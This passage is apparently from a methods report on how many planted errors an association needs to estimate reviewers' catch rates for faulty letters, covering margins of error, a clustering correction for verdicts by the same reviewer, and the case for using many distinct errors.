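which assumes the least favourable case, a catch rate of 50%. A margin of ten percentage points requires 96 planted errors, and a margin of five requires 384. These numbers apply to each catch rate that the association wants to know. If it wants to compare wrong dates with missing notices at a margin of ten points, it needs about 96 errors of each kind.

The intervals are too narrow if some reviewers are much better than others, because ten verdicts from one person provide less information than ten from different people. A standard correction divides the number of verdicts by

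1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of planted errors per reviewer and r is the correlation between verdicts by the same person. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 verdicts are worth only about 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 31% and 57%. More reviewers with fewer letters each would reduce this problem.

Giving every reviewer the same letters makes the estimate less certain. Dong and colleagues collected 312 verdicts on planted errors, but there were only 26 different errors. If the verdicts were all independent, the margin of error around 44% would be about 6 percentage points. If every reviewer gave the same verdict on each error, it would be about 19 points. The real margin for other errors of the same kind is between the two, so the association should use 100 different faulty letters, even though they take longer to prepare.
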